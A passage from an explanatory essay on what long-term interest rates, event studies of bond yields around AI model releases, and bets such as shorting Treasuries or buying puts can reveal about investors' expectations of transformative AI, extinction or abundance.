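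Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model with this kind of inequality. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and that the people who set the price of safe bonds may end up consuming less.

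Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that investors influence prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a rich minority's wish to spend early would dominate. They also thought that growth of 30% a year was impossible without benefiting most people. The first argument depends on the rich being able and willing to borrow against uncertain gains, and the second is weaker for Maresca's 11%.

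In the 2023 paper's simplest case with limits on borrowing, the limits lower the interest rate but leave the effect of growth unchanged. That case assumes a household's risk of losing income is unrelated to how the whole economy is doing. AI that raises output by replacing workers would break this assumption.

Inequality could also lower rates without making anyone poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others do, so if most AI profits go to them, total saving rises and there is more money to lend. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero in which an AI boom lowers interest rates this way, and the lower rates help sustain high share prices.

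### What extra wealth can buy

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A person with ten coats gains little from an eleventh, but if AI also invents a treatment that adds ten healthy years of life, she has a new reason to want money.

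Philip Trammell has shown that new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high however much people consume. Chow and colleagues accept that in this case the prospect of abundance would not affect the interest rate. The same would be true if people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's, because equally shared growth would leave nobody feeling richer. These are extreme cases, but a milder version of either would reduce the effect of growth on the interest rate.

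The prospect of buying new goods or higher status doesn't change the effect of extinction on interest rates, since people can't enjoy either after they die. If investors expected money to stay as useful as ever despite abundance, the rate would reflect only the risk of extinction.

### Saving and investing before the change

People may also want to own as much as possible before transformative AI arrives, because if wages disappear afterwards, existing wealth could determine who controls the new machines. Chow and colleagues' rule leaves out this motive.

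A rush to save can raise or lower interest rates, depending on what people buy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an earlier paper by Maresca, models households that compete to own wealth before a breakthrough in AI. They accept a low return from productive capital because owning it may give them a share of what AI earns later. Lenders give up that advantage and want a higher rate, so interest rates rise well before the breakthrough. If people thought that government bonds gave them just as good a claim on those later earnings, the same rush would lower bond yields.

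Companies that expect AI to make new factories and data centres more profitable will borrow more to build them, which can also raise rates, even if no household changes its saving. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment at $7.6 trillion over five years, and a Reuters columnist thinks it may be influencing bonds more than the oil shock and inflation that were also unsettling the market. But companies would borrow just as much for data centres that later turned out to be useless. A rise in rates caused by this borrowing therefore shows that companies expect profits from AI, without showing that anyone expects it to transform the economy.

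Investment could also fall for a time. Andrews and Farboodi note that when a project is uncertain and hard to reverse, a company may wait for better information, and the delay reduces its demand for loans.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", describe a disagreement among Federal Reserve officials about AI's overall effect on interest rates. Governor Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, because companies will want more capital and households that expect higher wages will save less. Stephen Miran, a former governor, and Kevin Warsh, the current chair, expect AI to lower costs and expand what the economy can produce, which would let the Federal Reserve keep real rates lower without causing inflation.

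### Why a high rate has no single meaning

Even if all the premises held, nobody could tell from a high rate what investors feared or hoped for. In each row below, impatience is 1% and γ is 1. The fourth column shows any extra return lenders demand because the government is borrowing heavily.

| What investors expect | Growth | Yearly risk of extinction | Extra return for heavy government borrowing | Real rate |
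|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 2% | 0% | 0 points | 3% |
| A serious risk of extinction | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 5% |
| An economic boom | 4% | 0% | 0 points | 5% |
| Large deficits | 2% | 0% | 2 points | 5% |

In Chow and colleagues' model, it is hard to tell from interest rates whether people expect extinction or abundance. Under Cotra's forecast, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The rate depends mostly on when AI arrives, so it could help estimate that date but is nearly useless for predicting whether humanity will survive.

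Government deficits are a plausible alternative explanation for rising interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, which is close to what a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add. Economists mainly attribute the increase to AI and expected growth in government debt, but Christensen and Rudebusch find that news about either explains little of it.

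The yield on an ordinary bond also includes compensation for expected inflation and for the risk that inflation will be higher than expected. Inflation-linked bonds remove most of this compensation, but American ones repay at least the original sum at maturity even if prices have fallen, which could matter if AI makes goods cheaper. If a new ten-year bond has a quoted real yield of 1% and prices then fall by 3% a year, the buyer's real return is about 4%. Investors who expected such a fall might therefore accept a low quoted yield, and an observer could wrongly conclude that they had little faith in AI.

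Share prices may not show whether investors expect extinction or abundance. Extinction would make shares worthless and abundance could bring huge profits, but a higher interest rate also makes future profits worth less today. If impatience is 1%, γ is 2 and profits grow at the same steady rate as the economy, shares are worth about 33 times next year's profits when growth is 2%, and 20 times when it is 4%. Share prices may also not reflect abundance if the companies that profit most are privately owned or governments take much of the gain.

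Andrews and Farboodi use a more precise comparison, between an ordinary and an inflation-linked government bond that mature on the same date. If investors come to believe that there is a 20% chance of extinction before then, and change no other belief, both bonds lose 20% of their value and the ratio of their prices stays the same. If the ratio changes, investors must have revised their beliefs about futures in which money still has value, such as their forecasts of inflation. But a 20% chance of abundance so great that nobody needed money would also reduce both prices by 20%, so the comparison can't distinguish it from extinction.

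## What bond prices have done as AI advanced

Real interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first looked for signs of AI in them. In January 2023, when their post appeared, 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 1.42% a year above inflation. The yield averaged 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.73% in May 2026, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. It had reached 3.19% by 23 November 2026, according to market data in *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German finance site aktiencheck.

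Yields on shorter bonds rose too. The 10-year real yield averaged 1.29% in January 2023 (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2025) and 2.78% in October 2026 (2026 edition). The 20-year yield rose from 2.50% to 2.92% between May and September 2026 (ALFRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026).

By the end of 2025, the 30-year yield had risen by almost 1.2 points, close to the 1.1 points that Chow and colleagues' model adds for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But the yield rose even more before the AI boom, from −0.42% in December 2021 to 1.60% in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that November. In the four years since, the yield has risen by a further 1.6 points. Yields had also reached such levels before. The 10-year real yield averaged 2.89% in November 2008, when few investors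 can have been thinking about transformative AI.

The financial commentator Wolf Richter attributes much of the rise since 2021 to the Federal Reserve. During the pandemic, the Fed bought a large share of the small market in inflation-linked bonds, which pushed the 30-year real yield down to −0.6% by the end of 2021. The yield rose sharply once the Fed wound down its purchases and then began shrinking its holdings. The Fed still owned 17.6% of these bonds in July 2026 (Richter 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). Richter also blames investors' worries about inflation and the amount of new government debt.

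Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026) attributes high yields in 2026 to inflation, expected rate rises, the budget deficit and the war with Iran, which disrupted oil and gas supplies. It also cites AI, because technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres and their spending stimulates the economy.

Expectations about the Fed can move real yields quickly. In November 2026, the 10-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days, while expected inflation stayed near 2.2%. An earlier *US-Anleihen* article (2026) attributes the jump to investors preparing for a tougher Fed. Because so many things move yields, nobody can isolate the effect of AI by comparing yields several years apart.

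### Looking at yields around model releases

An event study is meant to isolate the effect of one kind of news by measuring how prices move around the dates when it arrives. Suppose a bond yields 4.5% three weeks before a new AI model comes out and 4.4% three weeks after, a fall of 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points. One such fall means little, because the 30-year real yield changed by an average of 11 basis points from one month to the next between 2023 and 2025. A fall that recurs across many releases is stronger evidence, because the effects of other news should roughly cancel out if that news is equally likely to push yields up or down.

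A lower yield means a higher price. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $26.70 at a yield of 4.5% and $27.48 at 4.4%, so this fall in yield raises its price by about 3%.

Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to US government bonds. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025. They chose these companies because their models were most often near the top of Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from different AIs.

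They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side. Many of these windows overlap, so they used a regression that splits each day's change in yield among all the releases whose windows include that day.

On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. It was hard to distinguish from chance for one-year bonds but clearer for bonds of five years or more.

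Andrews and Farboodi used tests designed for small samples to judge how often such a fall would happen by chance. In one, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and measured the change in yields around them. In another, they kept the real dates but slid the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Sliding the yields preserves any pattern in the release dates, such as companies hurrying to answer a rival's launch, but it needs extra data at the end, so only 22 dates were left.

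They also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using Metaculus forecasts of when a single AI system would first pass a demanding set of tests. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases, which they counted as good news, and later around the other 13.

The table shows p-values corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value of 0.04 means that if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held, a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time.

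| Test | Days on each side | All releases | AI forecast moved earlier | AI forecast moved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 15 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates | 30 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields | 15 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Shifted yields | 30 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the good-news releases over the shorter window and weaker elsewhere. A clear result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but a further test supports a difference. Across all 30 releases, yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by more. For 10-year inflation-linked bonds, the rank correlation was 0.61 over the shorter window (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Over the longer window it was 0.22, and the corrected p-value for all the bonds rose from 0.003 to 0.441.

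The main results in the 2025 version of the paper covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Its abstract also reported that yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, and said this suggested that investors expected consumption to grow more slowly or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The 2026 version gives this as one of several possible explanations and concludes that the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

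### Why would good news lower yields?

If investors expected AI to bring either extinction or much faster growth, signs of faster AI progress should raise real yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell instead. Several explanations fit this result, but each has other implications that can be checked.

| Explanation for the fall | What else it predicts | What Andrews and Farboodi found |
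|---|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth because AI has disappointed them | The largest falls follow bad news about AI progress | The falls follow good news |
| Investors think extinction or extreme abundance less likely | Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same length rise equally in price | At longer maturities, ordinary bonds rise more |
| Investors are less sure about long-run growth, so they save more | Yields fall more on longer bonds | The fall in ordinary yields after good news varies little with maturity |
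| AI profits go to people who own shares | Share prices rise | The S&P 500 index and Nvidia's shares show no clear change |
| AI improves public finances, making government debt safer | Insurance against a US default gets cheaper | Its price shows little systematic change |

None of these results is decisive, because share prices are noisy and investors may not all react the same way. But they make the simplest explanations hard to accept.

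The size of the effect is another problem. In a simple model with γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. If the yearly chance fell that far and never rose between releases, investors must have put it at 2.93% or more before ChatGPT. A yearly chance of 2.93% implies a 59% chance of extinction or extreme abundance within 30 years, yet the 30-year real yield at the time was only 1.6%.

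It is hard to see why investors would repeatedly become more worried between releases and less worried around them. A fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth is also hard to believe, since it would reduce an ordinary growth rate of 2% to about 0.5%.

Uncertainty plays almost no role in the same model, but the model assumes that possible growth rates follow a bell curve. It could therefore miss a small chance of severe losses, such as a worker losing her job to AI and becoming much poorer. Fear of such a loss could grow when AI improves faster than expected, which would explain why yields fall after good news. This fear could also affect yields through the people who buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's model, without lowering total growth.

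Andrews and Farboodi suggest that yields may not rise after bad news because the news was not very bad. Metaculus also forecasts the probability that human-level AI will arrive before 2040. Around the 13 releases when the forecast date of general AI moved later, this probability still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But it was above 95% from autumn 2023, so nearly all these changes happened around the earliest releases.

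### Is government debt a bet on AI?

Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that yields on government debt can fall even if investors expect faster growth. In their view, the value of government debt depends on future taxes minus future spending on everything except interest. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax, partly because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending rises much less, because health care costs for older people depend mainly on how many there are, and Social Security payments rise with prices, not wages, once a person starts receiving them.

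Kung, Lustig and Paron use the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, which imply that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for ten years, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even after allowing for the higher interest rates that growth normally brings.

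They say that fully pricing this in would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. Around the 17 releases they discuss, the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days. At their rate, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 percentage points per release, or 0.22 points over all 17, to explain that fall. These changes are much more plausible than the ones the simple model requires, and they go in the direction one would expect from good news about AI.

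Some of the post's numbers are inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives 101 basis points for the same extra growth. It also gives 1.07% as the growth in tax revenue for each 1% of economic growth, but later describes the whole argument as depending on a figure of 1.53%. The bondholders' gain also depends on politics, because Congress could return the extra revenue through tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

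A more serious difficulty is that corporate bond yields fell too. If AI made only government debt safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened after good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that it narrowed slightly, though the change could easily be due to chance. But the same news might also make companies look safer, which would hide the effect on government debt. The price of insurance against a US default is somewhat better evidence, although they checked only five-year contracts.

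### Open and closed models

Nearly all the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's main list are of closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. He started with the list in the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and added models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025.

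He measures changes in yields over 15 trading days on each side of a release, relative to their general trend. He estimates the effects of open and closed releases together because many of their windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi later adopted a similar regression. The table shows the changes he found for 30-year bonds.

| Type of bond | After closed releases | After open releases |
|---|---|---|
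| Ordinary | Down 13–18 basis points | Up 11–15 basis points |
| Inflation-linked | Down 7–10 basis points | Up 7–9 basis points |

When he combined all 47 releases, their effects on yields roughly cancelled out. This is his answer to what he calls a puzzle in the 2025 results, which implied that the 2023 and 2024 releases had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. If open releases pushed yields back up, AI releases as a whole may have had little lasting effect, so there may be no collapse in growth expectations to explain.

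It is not clear why two versions of much the same technology would move yields in opposite directions. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, so more of them may want to borrow. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to make growth or catastrophe more likely. He cannot distinguish between these explanations with his data.

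The models' quality, how far they lag behind the best ones, and whether Chinese companies made them do not seem to explain the difference between open and closed releases. To check whether the difference was due to chance, he shuffled the releases into random groups, which seldom differed as much as open and closed models did. The rise after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, because in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

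Björkegren's results conflict with the explanations above. Metaculus forecasts for general AI moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases, so if yields reflected the expected date of general AI, they should have moved in the same direction after both. If AI makes government debt safer by raising productivity, open models should do this too. Björkegren also found no consistent difference in yields between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. That weakens Andrews and Farboodi's main evidence that yields respond to the speed of AI progress, although combining open and closed releases could hide the pattern.

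### How much can 30 dates show?

Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but there were only about 800 trading days between November 2022 and December 2025, so the windows overlap. An average day in 2025 fell inside about four of them. Dividing each day's movement in yields among several releases works only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up, but a minor update and a major advance probably don't affect investors equally.

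The 30-year real yield also rose during gaps between the releases on Andrews and Farboodi's list. The list has no release between 11 July and 3 November 2023, and FRED's monthly figures show the yield rising from 1.69% in July to 2.48% in October. The list has none between 12 September 2024 and 30 January 2025, when the yield rose from 1.93% to 2.50%. These increases total 1.36 percentage points, more than the yield's net rise from January 2023 to December 2025.

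Yields look lower around releases partly because these four companies released nothing major during two long rises in yields. The windows extend partway into both gaps but miss much of each rise. If companies time their launches to respond to each other, releases will cluster and leave long gaps more often than random dates would. The test that shifts yields allows for this, and its results are weaker.

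Other news can also coincide with a release. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model, and a banking panic sends investors into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results after dropping any single date. When they dropped some combinations of two or three dates, yields still fell after good news, but the result was no longer statistically significant.

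They also tried to account for news unrelated to AI by controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of news articles. In addition, they drew their random dates from the days of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions and other events that might move yields. The fall in long-term yields after good news about AI was still larger than chance would easily explain. This makes a coincidence with one of these events less likely, but it cannot rule out unmeasured influences.

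Yields began to fall two to three weeks before the average release, and leaks may explain why. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days early, and government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 before it came out. A prediction market on GPT-5's launch began to move four days in advance, according to Björkegren, although information about the model had been emerging for months. Yields began to fall earlier than this market moved, which could be due to earlier leaks or to a trend unrelated to AI.

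The choice of events can also change the result. DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model on 20 January 2025, and press reports blamed it for a sharp fall in Nvidia's shares a week later. R1 is not in Andrews and Farboodi's main list, but Google and OpenAI released models on 30 and 31 January, so any effect R1 had on bonds counts towards those releases. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results when they added DeepSeek and Meta to the list, but the larger set of open models in Björkegren's study reduced the overall effect to about zero.

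His study confirms that yields fell after closed releases, but it is only a partial replication because it uses the same bond market and many of the same dates. Andrews and Farboodi also analysed the 2025 releases separately and found that yields fell after good news that year too, though the single-year estimate is imprecise.

Models released in 2026 could provide another test, ideally with the list of releases, the length of the window and the Metaculus question all fixed in advance. But the 10-year real yield rose by 0.6 percentage points between June and October 2026, so an effect of ten basis points would be hard to distinguish from the effects of the war, inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve.

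## Betting through the bond market

A person who thinks bond investors underrate transformative AI can sell long-term bonds short, betting that those investors will change their minds. If Chow and colleagues' model is right, long-term interest rates will rise as investors come to expect extinction or explosive growth. Existing long-term bonds will then lose value, and the short seller will profit. She can collect while everyone is still alive, but only if other investors come to share her view in time.

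To sell a bond short, she borrows it, sells it for, say, $10,000, and later buys an identical one to return to the lender. If the price has dropped to $7,000 by then, she keeps $3,000, less her costs. Chow and colleagues suggested doing this with shares in LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked US government bonds. They also listed three funds, TBF, TBT and TTT, that bet against ordinary government bonds with more than 20 years to run, so the investor doesn't have to sell short herself. The funds bet one, two and three times the investor's money, respectively. The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano had written that he was, or had been, short 30-year government bonds.

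### How far the price falls

Duration measures how strongly a bond's price responds to changes in its yield. A bond with a duration of 20 years loses roughly 20% of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point. LTPZ's duration was 18.93 years in May 2024, according to PIMCO's *15+ Year U.S. TIPS Index Exchange-Traded Fund*.

Chow and colleagues calculated the effect of a 3 percentage point rise in real rates, the increase their model gives for Cotra's forecast. LTPZ has a duration of 20 years, so it would fall by 3 × 20 = 60%.

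This rule is accurate only for small changes. Take a bond that pays $100 in 20 years and nothing before then. At a yield of 2% it costs $67.30, and at 5% it costs $37.69, a fall of 44%. The rule overstates the fall because each further point cuts the price by a percentage of an already lower price. The same effect works against the short seller when yields fall. If the yield fell by 3 points, to −1%, the bond would cost $122.26, and she would lose 82% of the amount she had sold.

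Chow and colleagues estimated the gain on TTT, a triple-leveraged fund, by multiplying a rise in interest rates of 3 percentage points by a duration of 18 and by the leverage of 3. They called the resulting 162% gain "mouth-watering". One reader objected that 162% over ten years is only about 10% a year, no better than shares had done. Another pointed out that a duration of 18 years doesn't mean an 18-year wait, and that the whole gain could come in one year if rates moved that fast.

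Both are right, and the trade's appeal depends on which case a person expects. A 162% gain is 38% a year if it takes three years and 10% a year if it takes ten. The first reader also noted that TTT had lost about 85% over the previous decade. If someone gives even odds to a 162% gain and an 80% loss over ten years, her $10,000 becomes $14,100 on average. That is a return of 3.5% a year, with a 50% chance of losing $8,000.

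### Borrowing instead of selling short

Borrowing for a long period at a fixed rate is also a bet on a rise in real interest rates. Suppose someone borrows $100,000 for 20 years at a real rate of 2%, with everything due at the end. She will owe $148,600. If rates then jump to 5%, she can spend $56,000 on a bond that will cover the whole debt and keep the other $44,000, which is the same 44% gain that the short seller makes.

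The borrower gets her money immediately, whereas a short seller's broker normally holds the proceeds of the sale as security. She can spend the loan before extinction, and nobody will collect the debt afterward, so the loan can help her even if no other investor ever changes his mind. For someone who expects extinction without warning, a fixed-rate loan is therefore better than a short sale, within the limits lenders set on personal loans.

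### What it costs to wait

A short seller has to pay the bond's lender the interest the lender would have received. In November 2026, iShares gave a yield of 5.26% for TLT, its fund of ordinary US government bonds with more than 20 years to maturity. At that yield, shorting $10,000 of the fund costs $526 a year in interest.

How much this matters depends on the interest the broker pays her on the proceeds. At 4%, her net cost is $126 a year, and with a duration of 18 years, a yield rise of 0.07 points a year would cover it. If she earns no interest, she needs a rise of 0.29 points a year. That is 2.9 points over ten years, so waiting that long would use up nearly all of her gain from a 3-point rise. She may also owe a fee for borrowing the shares, and if she shorts inflation-linked bonds, she is liable for the inflation adjustment.

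Leveraged funds can also lose money when bond prices end where they began. ProShares' *UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury* explains that TTT aims to move three times as much as the bond index each day, in the opposite direction, and that results over longer periods can be very different. Suppose bond prices rise by 1% one day and return to their starting point the next. The fund loses 3% on the first day and gains 2.97% on the second, leaving it down 0.12%. If this pattern repeated for a year of 252 trading days, the fund would lose about 14%.

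Daily leverage can also help. If bond prices fell steadily, the gains would compound to more than 162%. But prices seldom move that steadily, and the fund charges 0.95% a year, according to Stock Analysis' *ProShares UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury (TTT)*. MyPlanIQ's *ProShares UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury TTT* reports a total return of −94% from March 2012 to June 2026, which would have turned $10,000 into about $580 with every payout reinvested.

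### Returns since January 2023

The trade has made money since Chow and colleagues proposed it, but much less than the rise in yields would suggest. In the table, the annual returns for LTPZ come from the data site Total Real Returns, and those for TLT come from BlackRock's *iShares 20+ Year Treasury Bond ETF* and iShares. The TBT figures, before and after inflation, are also from Total Real Returns. The TTT result is an estimate based on the latest price from Stock Analysis and the payouts and yields on MyPlanIQ.

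| Position opened at the start of 2023 | Held until | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short LTPZ (inflation-linked bonds) | 19 November 2026 | 7%, before fees and any interest on the proceeds |
| Short TLT (ordinary bonds) | 24 November 2026 | 4%, before fees and any interest on the proceeds |
| TBT (double leverage) | 28 August 2026 | 34%, or 19% after inflation |
| TTT (triple leverage) | 18 November 2026 | About 34%, plus payouts made in 2026 |

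The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.6 percentage points over this period. The duration rule implies a fall of about 30% in LTPZ's price. But the fund's holders received interest and inflation adjustments that offset most of the fall in price, and a short seller had to pay those. She made about $670 on $10,000 sold short in nearly four years.

Little of TBT's higher return of 34% can have come from falling bond values, since TLT's holders lost only about 4% in total. A fund that is short twice its own assets earns short-term interest on roughly three times those assets, because it holds both its investors' cash and the proceeds of the bonds it has sold. At a rate of 4% a year, this interest would come to 12% of the fund's assets each year. TBT's investors therefore profited largely from high short-term rates, and no theory of transformative AI had led them to expect those rates.

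TTT was also volatile. It lost 19.85% in January 2023, the month of the post, according to PortfoliosLab. The site's monthly returns imply that an investor who bought at the start of the year was down 21% by the end of April and up 53% by the end of October. MyPlanIQ's figures imply that she had lost about 5% by the new year, counting payouts. She would have done very well by selling in October, but she could not have known to sell then from the argument about AI.

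### Losing money on a correct belief

The trade can fail even for someone who is right about AI. Suppose an investor correctly predicts that AI will cause human extinction in ten years. She sells short $10,000 of the 20-year bonds at a yield of 2% and deposits $3,000 of her own as collateral. After interest on her cash, the position costs her $100 a year.

| What bond yields do | Her result |
|---|---|
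| Rise to 5% within two years | She gains about $4,200, with eight years to use it |
| Rise to 5% in the final month | She gains about $3,400, with almost no time to use it |
| Stay at 2% | She pays about $1,000 in costs and cannot use her collateral |
| Fall to 0.5% in a recession, then rise to 5% | She loses about $3,450 in the recession, and her broker closes the position before the rise |

She hoped for only the first outcome. In the fourth, she is right about AI and about where yields will end up, but she still loses all her collateral. A larger deposit would protect her, but it would lock up even more of her money in the time she expects to have before the world ends.

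The fourth outcome could happen without an ordinary recession, because fear of AI could lower yields by making people save more. This is one possible reason yields fell around model releases.

Chow and colleagues acknowledged that the market might first move the wrong way and force the trader out, and that AI might kill everyone overnight, before prices could adjust. They thought that refusing the trade because of the second risk required believing in a sudden AI takeover and strongly doubting that investors would anticipate it.

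### Would informed investors correct the rate?

Chow and colleagues estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds. Privately held bonds were worth $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years, so a 3-percentage-point rise in all yields would cut their value by about $2 trillion. Roughly half of that loss would come from bonds maturing in more than ten years. The researchers thought it unlikely that shrewd investors would pass up so much profit.

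A critic of the post replied that shrewd investors have no reason to bet on near-term transformative AI, because their money would be tied up until they were either dead or too rich to care. The critic compared the bet to a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. If money is useless by then, the machine is worth nothing to whoever owns it on the last day. Nobody should buy it the day before, and by the same reasoning nobody should buy it any earlier, unless they hope to sell it to someone more foolish.

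The comparison is only partly fair, because a short position pays when yields rise, which could be years before the event. But yields rise only if other people save less or companies borrow more, so the short seller is betting on what other people will come to believe, and when. If everyone else remains unconvinced until the end, she is in the same position as the owner of the machine.

An investor who believes in short timelines can spend more instead, which would raise interest rates if enough people did it. The critic pointed out that no single person can spend enough to matter. The world saves about $30 trillion a year, so a billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion would reduce its savings by about 0.003%. He thought rates would move only if tens of millions of people changed their habits. On this view, long-term interest rates reflect the beliefs of well-off savers in general more than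 those of the best-informed investors.

A commenter on an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish doubted that professional money managers would close the gap. Analysts earn rewards for picking shares that beat other shares, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to stop saving. The commenter concluded that share prices could be efficient relative to one another while the general level of interest rates was wrong.

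The claim about spending is sound. The claim about money managers holds for advice to stop saving, but not for forecasts of other people's behaviour. A bond trader who correctly predicts that savers will get scared next year can make his clients a lot of money, and they will pay him for it. He has much less reason to care whether savers will get scared in 2045.

The weakest premise is that money becomes useless in every future with transformative AI. The critic accepted it only for the sake of argument, and thought many investors expected some outcomes in which savings still mattered. One reader said he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon, but they were betting on it through AI shares, which they thought would return more than a bet on interest rates. They also liked cheap 30-year mortgages. By his account, such investors control far too little of the world's capital to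 move bond prices without ordinary savers.

Chow and colleagues' examples of market foresight involve quicker rewards. They note that after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices seem to have reflected which company was responsible before any official finding. Traders who guessed right could expect the facts to come out while they still held the shares. Someone who correctly predicts extinction in 2050 can't expect this, so efficient trading after Challenger is weak evidence that 30-year interest rates are correct.

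### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen made a broader version of the argument in *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), where he asked why people who expect doom do not bet against the stock market. He listed ten answers that he considered superficial, including that they don't know when the world will end, that they have made more money from Nvidia, and that money will be useless if the world is ending. He recommended spending a small percentage of one's wealth on put options.

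A put gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. The buyer can't lose more than she paid, and no broker can force her to close her position early. She therefore avoids the danger that ruins the short seller in the recession, although her put may expire before the crash.

Cowen repeated the advice in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), in answer to the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it will kill everyone. For him, betting against shares would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen told people in this position to keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a severe fall. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which the holders of these puts could cash in.

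This answers the first half of Chivers's objection, since a person can own both shares and puts. Whether the puts are worth buying depends on their price. Suppose a share index stands at $100, and a put costing 50 cents gives the right to sell it at $60 within a year. If the index crashes to $40, the put pays $20, or 40 times its cost. The buyer breaks even on average if the chance of such a crash is 2.5%.

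Suppose she puts the risk of extinction from AI at 2% a year, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that extinction would follow a crash early enough for her to spend the winnings. That adds only 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a useful payout. Unless she thinks other causes add at least 2 points, she should refuse the put, even though she is extremely worried about AI.

The answer can change if she would use the money to prevent the catastrophe. If a dollar during the panic would do five times as much good as a dollar now, the 0.5% chance is enough for her to break even. Cowen's comparison with insurance therefore applies to a campaigner who expects a long and visible crisis, but not to someone who expects the point of no return to pass before shares fall.

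In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen finds it suspicious to expect that prices will not fall in advance. He argues that anyone who expects this is predicting that neither events nor further argument will persuade any more investors, and he asks why such a person should be so confident herself. He also suggests using the winnings to relieve suffering in Somalia for the few years that remain.

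Investors who come to fear extinction may still keep their shares, since moving into bonds or cash would not protect them. If they save less, share prices could fall, but expectations of faster profit growth may offset this.

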